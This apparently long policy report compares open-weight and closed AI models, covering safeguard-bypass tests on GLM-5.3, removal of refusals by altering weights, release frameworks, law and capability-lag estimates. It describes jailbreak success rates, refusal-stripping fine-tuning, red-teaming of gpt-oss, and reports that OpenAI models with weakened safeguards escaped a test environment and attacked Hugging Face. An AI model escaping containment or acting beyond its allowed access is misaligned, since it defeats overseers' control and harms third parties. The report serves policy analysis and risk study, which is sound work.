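GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of them worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. The 100% figure comes from a copy of GLM-5.3 whose weights the researchers had altered. Claude's customers can't alter its weights, so this part of the comparison mostly reflects the fact that GLM-5.3's weights are open and Claude's are closed.

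Kumari reports that the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to around 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while leaving the model's scientific abilities broadly similar. Tom's Hardware gives a refusal rate of 6% after the change. Several other developers published their own altered versions within days of the launch.

Tom's Hardware replies that few criminals could afford to run the model. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight accelerators, rented for about $30 an hour in total, would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. This would discourage a teenager acting alone, but a ransomware gang can make far more from a single victim. The calculation also seems to assume that the machines handle one request at a time. They normally handle many at once, which makes each token much cheaper.

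Another reply is that earlier warnings about open-weight models were exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July. K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so in 20 on average. These results were reassuring about K3, but GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits by September. How much harm GLM-5.3's release adds still depends on what attackers could do without it.

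CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anthropic said the two sets of findings on the model's abilities broadly agreed. The claim that Claude resisted the same techniques comes from Anthropic alone. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities too, but they object that Z.ai gave those abilities to everyone without meaningful safeguards.

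### Amodei's targeted limits

Amodei supports limits on dangerous models, but he opposes a general ban on open weights. In the July statement on Anthropic's website, he says his greatest fear is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Such a government could use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be one a company trained in secret for the Chinese army, and a ban on open weights would not prevent that. This is why he puts so much emphasis on keeping advanced chips out of China.

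His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models, or that the models will behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may increase this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. His main example is a model that helps someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines quickly, took much longer to protect people than an attacker might take to start a pandemic.

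Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he would let the results decide whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. The tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to them, at least for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

For the most capable open-weight models, mandatory tests could still amount to a ban. A closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring switched on. A realistic test of an open-weight model has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so the model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability or is very hard to retrain. Amodei doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails, but Anthropic had said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models. If a developer's most capable model was also its best at hacking, the developer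 might then have no lawful way to release the weights.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's security argument sound in principle but notes that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei proposes exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would spare a small team this cost until it built a model close to the frontier.

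### Commercial interests

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so it would gain if governments made open ones harder to publish. Axios made the same point about closed developers generally. David Sacks goes further and accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering a share sale and that closed developers are losing business to cheaper open models. It suggests this might explain the GLM-5.3 report, but calls the idea "mere speculation".

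Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejects the accusation that he is protecting Anthropic's business. The Decoder finds him at least consistent, since he has also warned about his own models. It notes that those warnings helped bring about the American order against them. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best product because of the order. Commercial interest also doesn't fully explain companies' public positions, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter in favour of open weights.

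Anthropic's financial motive is a good reason to check its claims, and some of them are easy to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it. Outsiders have a harder time checking Claude, because they may lose their accounts if they try to break its safeguards, and only Anthropic can see everything the filters do. The comparison between the two models therefore rests partly on Anthropic's word.

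### When a closed developer loses control

Closed release protects the public only if the developer can control its own models. The best-known evidence that a developer may be unable to comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had kept the models' weights private, but it had weakened their safeguards itself for a test, and the models escaped from the test environment.

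Publishing the weights would not have prevented this attack. Open developers also have to test their models before release, and a company that trains a model to hack in a practice environment, as Z.ai did, runs a similar risk that the model will escape. The case for outside inspection of developers' internal work is therefore much the same whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

OpenAI was also able to deactivate one of the models afterwards. If OpenAI had already published that model's weights, anyone with the computers to run it could have used it to attack other targets. But OpenAI's control of the weights didn't protect Hugging Face, which detected the attack on its own.

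## Conditional and delayed release

Most arguments for keeping weights private concern models with dangerous abilities, and some of these arguments hold only until defenders have had time to prepare. Many researchers and some developers therefore favour conditional release, in which a company may publish a model's weights if tests suggest that nobody can do serious harm with them. Otherwise it waits, releases the model in stages or keeps it closed.

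Leading developers already make conditional promises of this kind. Zhang describes the frontier safety policies that became common after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In these policies, a company names a level of ability in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches it, such as offering the model only to verified customers or not releasing it at all. A company that publishes a model's weights can't revise that decision later, so it has to predict what strangers will do to the model.

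### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at such a prediction before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that a skilled, well-funded attacker would download the weights, and they modified the model as they thought the attacker would. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and gave it further training in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and rewarded the model for good answers, while letting it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text.

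The altered gpt-oss did worse in both subjects than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download. Zhang reports results from a biology test of troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but wouldn't advance them much, and went ahead with it.

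This was a much more serious test than counting how often the finished model refused harmful questions. But both comparisons become less reassuring over time. Being slightly worse than o3 was acceptable because o3 was below High. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a newer product, as High in July 2025, so an open-weight model slightly worse than that one might not have passed. Comparison with other open-weight models has a similar flaw, because every release raises the baseline for the next one.

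A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and attackers can keep trying for years with better methods. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic admitted that, after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

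The effect of a release condition therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. Most models will pass if a developer may publish unless tests reveal a danger. But if the developer must first rule the danger out, probably no model near the frontier will pass, and the condition will amount to a ban on publishing the best models.

### A procedure from Z.ai and Concordia AI

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, proposed a full procedure for such decisions in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The procedure covers only models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to the risk, so ordinary small models are exempt.

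A developer starts by estimating what people could do with the model after altering it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organizations with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model, which may give ordinary users abilities they could not have unlocked themselves. The developer should therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

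The developer then weighs this danger against society's ability to withstand it. A model that knows some virology does less harm if companies that make DNA to order check every request for dangerous sequences. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next.

The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgment | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
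| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even after people alter the model | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers a hosted service while it considers publishing |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger, such as biological threats, set out in an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Suspends or postpones release |

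If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only others can help, such as hosting websites that remove copies. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever it makes a material change to the training data, the later training, the design, the tools the model can use or the form of release. GLM-5.3 shows why, since further training alone made it far better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

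The amount of checking depends on how an open-weight model compares with closed ones. A model that exceeds the closed frontier should have the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only light checks. This saves effort, but if closed models become very dangerous, an open-weight model well below the frontier could still help someone start an epidemic, and light checks could miss that.

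Tse and colleagues don't give a score at which a model changes zone. They recommend an overall judgment, which the developer will usually make about its own product. Z.ai has an interest in a procedure that allows open release, and the document cites Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as a good example.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after the weights were published.

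Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it hadn't aimed for such a large improvement in exploiting them.

On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two days later Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to paying developers through its own service, at the same price as GLM-5.2, and said it would release the weights on August 28. *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reported both. Z.ai kept its promise to publish the weights after about two weeks, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*.

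Z.ai says it protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training it to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Anthropic's researchers later bypassed them.

The licence also changed. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that companies that sell access to the new model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including their affiliates', must now pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. This might make Microsoft or Amazon more careful, but smaller hosts don't need a review, and criminals will ignore the licence.

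Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, so the scans could help the volunteers who maintain these projects.

While the large model was still under evaluation, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. In Anthropic's later tests, this smaller model combined two known flaws into a working exploit for about $20. A developer that delays only its flagship can therefore still release much of the capability it was worried about.

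A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese company before Z.ai that had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. That makes Z.ai's delay a useful precedent, but the company announced its length at the start and named the exact release day with more than a week of testing left. A bad enough result might have changed the plan, but Z.ai didn't say what that result would be. The model card gives many scores for programming and hacking but no findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation. On this evidence, Z.ai delayed the weights but didn't clearly make their release conditional on anything.

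### Releasing on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants American companies to publish weights regularly. Its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss doesn't know when, or whether, OpenAI will publish a successor. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%.

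The leading American developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. They have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from antitrust penalties for this cooperation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to companies that, in exchange, commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

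Congress would have to pass the law, and enough of the leading companies would have to want the protection. A company that preferred to keep all its weights private could decline. The government and the companies would also need evaluators they both trusted, with the power to delay a release. The plan would be easier to start because no Chinese company would have to agree to it, but it would not stop a dangerous Chinese release.

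The Manhattan Institute admits that the released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that rivals could use them to copy the company's best work. It thinks this is possible, but only within a narrow range.

Timing narrows the range further. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is four months behind the American frontier. If an American company released each model's weights a year after first selling it, its open model would be about eight months behind the Chinese one. Some customers would still choose it for legal or political reasons. To compete on ability, the company would have to release the weights within about four months, which would leave less time for testing and for selling the model at a high price.

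In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government set standards for performance and safety and promise to pay any American developer that releases an open-weight model meeting them. The payments would have to total tens of billions of dollars. The money would help developers recover training costs, and only those whose models were safe enough would receive it. But the government would first have to define "safe enough", and a generous prize would put pressure on it to define the term loosely.

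### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

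Many well-known open-weight models probably don't qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get separate permission. The Kimi K3.1 Pro licence requires this of hosts with more than $20 million in revenue, and the GLM-5.3 licence requires it of hosts with more than $10 billion.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. Tse and colleagues note that these duties apply to open-weight models too.

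Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion and would need about 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for the original GLM-5, so GLM-5.3 may fall below the threshold despite its hacking ability, depending on how much later training added. The European Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons.

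Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. An order would have to come before publication to be effective against an open-weight model. Someone who substantially changes a model can become responsible for it under the Act. However, the Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

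American policy relies more on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government institute now called CAISI test models before release. A developer without such an agreement can publish its weights first, and CAISI can then download them and report what it finds. In 2024, long before GLM-5.3, an American government agency concluded that the added risk of open models didn't justify restricting them. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion piece from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomes this conclusion. The agency also advised the government to keep watching for evidence that would change its conclusion, but Zhang points out that governments still have no clear procedure for restricting a release if such evidence appears.

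California goes a little further with SB 53, a state law that requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, whether or not they publish weights. The law doesn't restrict which models they may release.

The US Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage the use of American open models and have the government regularly announce risks from models made by "foreign adversaries". Congress advanced it on September 1, 2026, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper that says the bill applies double standards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) still described it as a bill on September 6. Neither account suggests that it would stop Chinese companies from publishing models or Americans from downloading them.

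Export controls can't do much about published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Limits on chip sales, an obvious candidate, can slow the next model's development but do little against criminals who rent servers by the hour.

China has the most direct power over the leading open-weight developers and has so far let them publish. In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that he closed with a call to guard against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them, though some observers took Xi's call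 for openness as a full endorsement of open weights.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because a strong model is expensive to run and anyone using one to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens would have to do so on platforms the state closely monitors. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason, but noted that the best Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking. He wrote this three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai still published the weights, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so greater hacking ability had not led Beijing to crack down by then. In September, a Chinese standards committee issued guidance asking open-source developers to disclose risks and state prohibited uses, which is much milder than a limit on release.

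### When one developer ignores the condition

None of these rules binds every company that could publish a dangerous model. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes, attackers will download the tenth developer's model.

Careful developers would then have less reason to stay careful. A company that judges its release by what it adds to existing models, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss, can argue that its model adds little because the dangerous ability is already available. The least careful developer can in this way lower the standard for all the others. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities avoids this, but companies that keep to it lose customers to the one that doesn't, with little gain in safety. Zhang doubts that voluntary policies would survive such pressure.

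Hedlin uses the same weakness to argue against an American ban. If American developers stopped publishing, people around the world would use Chinese models, which might have weaker safeguards. This is a good argument about ordinary users. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But a criminal can choose the least protected model available, even if a safer American one exists.

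Restraint by one company can still gain time. Suppose three open-weight developers reach a dangerous ability in March, May and September. If the first holds back and the second publishes, the public gets the ability two months later. If the second also holds back, the delay is six months. Restraint is worth most when a company is well ahead of the other open-weight developers. Z.ai may have been in this position in August, since GLM-5.3 sometimes took full control of a target program in the Anthropic test, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. A longer delay might therefore have made a real difference, although Z.ai couldn't have known how soon a competitor would catch up.

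The condition would be easier to enforce if few developers could build such a model and most of them answered to two governments. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Hedlin thinks the United States and China could more easily reach an agreement if both had leading open-weight models, because each would be giving up something similar. If only China had them, an American proposal might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. He also suggests that the United States share methods for making open weights safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

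An agreement between the two governments would still leave out developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Their models would matter less for now because they are further from the frontier. But as training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build a model with any given ability, and the two governments would have to bring in more countries to keep the agreement effective.

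## How far open-weight models are behind

Under the procedure that Z.ai and Concordia AI proposed in November 2026, an open-weight model needs more testing the closer it comes to the closed frontier, so a developer following the procedure has to know how close its model is. Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten. They differ partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier at some kinds of work than at others, and partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways. Some of the researchers' choices change the estimate by months.

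### Lag and score gap

The lag is how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the current best open-weight model. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given day.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In data published in May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

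The best closed model on April 20 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to about 7.8 points. The lag in time hardly changed, because it depends on when closed models passed the open model's score of 151.6.

The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka measures the lag on the day each developer publishes its weights, using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. On November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3, Fable 5.1 was 93 days old and K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown by 29 days. Most of the models Raschka checked were two to six months behind on release day, when the lag is shortest.

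Score gaps are hard to compare between indexes. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 92% of Claude Fable 5.2's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that K3.1 Pro has 47 points on Artificial Analysis's main index and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, which puts K3.1 Pro at 72% of Claude's score. Artificial Analysis had recently changed that index, and the Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added.

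Epoch AI calculated the lag and the score gap for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and they averaged four months and 8 points. It used a more lenient rule than the one in the Kimi K2.6 example, because the scores are estimates and a small difference may be chance. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

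Z.ai's GLM-5.1 shows why such a rule is useful. It scored 149.94 on April 7, 2026, exactly eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.00. A strict comparison puts GLM-5.1 more than eight months behind because of a 0.06-point difference. If the two models count as equal, the lag is less than five months, measured from November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5.

But the rule also makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI says the average would be six months if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Estimating the lag from the score gap gives a similar figure. The best closed score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and at that pace closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months is probably at the low end of what Epoch AI's data support.

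### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

CAISI found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treated the models like students sitting an exam, and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In its formula, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's performance was similar to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

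DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking. By release date, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

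Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on a separate Epoch AI cybersecurity index in October. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier.

Another way to measure the lag is to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark, say 40%, and an open-weight model doing the same. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks used this method and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public, and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

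| Estimate | Date | Tasks | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined in the ECI, 2023–2025 | 3 months | Average over levels of capability |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined in the ECI, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) | Average over days |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Closed model of similar estimated ability |
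| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Eight private and nine public benchmarks | 8–10 months on private ones, 4–6 on public ones | Time between first closed and first open-weight model to pass each score |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months (6–10 for models from most of 2025) | Closed model with similar results |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General and cyber benchmarks, for GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Closed model of similar estimated ability |
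| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | When closed models had the same score |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Mostly 2–6 months | Measured on the day of release |

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones. In practice the two comparisons are much the same, because the leading Chinese models it tested were open-weight.

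### The choice of tasks

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest very different lags depending on which tests are counted. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6, a model from February, on all three mathematics tests and one of two science tests. Those results alone would suggest no lag behind Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek was also well behind both models on hard security puzzles and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

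The mathematics tests no longer separate the best models, which all score above 90%. A model that could solve much harder problems would get almost the same score. These tests make the lag look short mainly because the closed models have little room left to improve on them.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no security background to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, which put it four months behind. AISI also has models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

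DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack against a simulated network. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI doesn't know whether such models get stuck because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't carry out a long plan. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

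On some security tasks, open-weight models have no measurable lag. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with deliberate flaws and had AI agents look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in the November 2026 results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat all five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

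The company built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But each application had only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. The company also tested no Anthropic models, and it ran every model inside its own four-agent system, which may have narrowed the differences between them. The test is good evidence that open-weight models can find ordinary flaws in websites, but it provides little evidence about the hardest attacks.

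### Public questions and developers' own scores

Some questions from public benchmarks end up in training data. A developer can also train a model on similar questions to raise its score, without making it much better at anything else. Both closed and open developers do this to some extent. Epoch AI thinks open developers may do it more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than you would expect from their public scores.

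Z.ai said that the coding ability of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. It also did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. On GPQA, whose questions are public, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91%.

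Testing problems may explain part of the longer lag on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks often use other hosts rather than the Chinese developers' own services, because they don't want the developers to see the questions. A host can set a model up badly without anyone noticing. Some developers of closed models have also had access to questions from tests that count as private, which could raise their models' scores.

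CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights on its own servers. It first checked that it could reproduce the developers' published GPQA scores. It still found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, so poor hosting can't fully explain the gap.

Benchmarks of either kind may also understate how far open-weight models lag in everyday use. The leading closed developers have more business customers and learn from their complaints, which may help their models with messy jobs that no benchmark covers. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

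### Getting the best from each model

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% worse on mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which told the model how to set out its answer. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have placed the model further behind.

Computing budgets can matter much more. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and half of those that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus puts open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, but a tester who gave the two kinds of model different budgets could find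 a much larger or smaller gap.

CAISI used the same budgets for all models when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI repeated its comparison after raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts to 50 million for each task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. A skilled attacker could also fine-tune a model for hacking, as OpenAI did in its tests of gpt-oss. For that attacker, the lag is shorter than the published estimates, which are more accurate for someone who uses the model unmodified.

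### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) describes the results as preliminary, because K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for milestones, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later milestones include reading and writing memory it shouldn't have access to, and the last is running the attacker's own code on the target.

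K3 earned 32% of the available points, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It scored well below the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their filters off. K3 could do a fair amount of the work on many flaws, but it never reached the last milestone, which is the result an attacker most wants. The American models reached it on about half of the 41 flaws.

K3 did better at attacking The Last Ones. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

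K3 was well behind the frontier on both tests, but by very different amounts. It was much closer on general ability, where Raschka puts the release of its weights 95 days after that of a closed model with an equal score. A customer choosing a model for office work could reasonably call K3 nearly as good as the leading models, while a security official could say it was far behind them.

The institutes didn't convert K3's results into a lag in months, but other CAISI figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests, so K3 was still behind it more than three months later. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had roughly the cyber ability of closed models from February. This suggests that K3 was three to six months behind when Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

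K3's score gap on ExploitBench was so large because closed models had improved very quickly that spring. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. When the best models improve that fast, a model only a few months behind can lack the most dangerous skills.

GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of this gap on ExploitBench by late August. In Anthropic's tests, it built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older. CAISI has also tested GLM-5.3, but the estimate of its lag in months comes from Epoch AI.

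Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is longer than Anthropic's comparison would suggest. The most likely reason is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find and exploit flaws, while Epoch AI's index presumably also covers other security work. The dates may also explain a small part of the difference, since Z.ai announced the model two weeks before it published the weights.

### Models the public can't use

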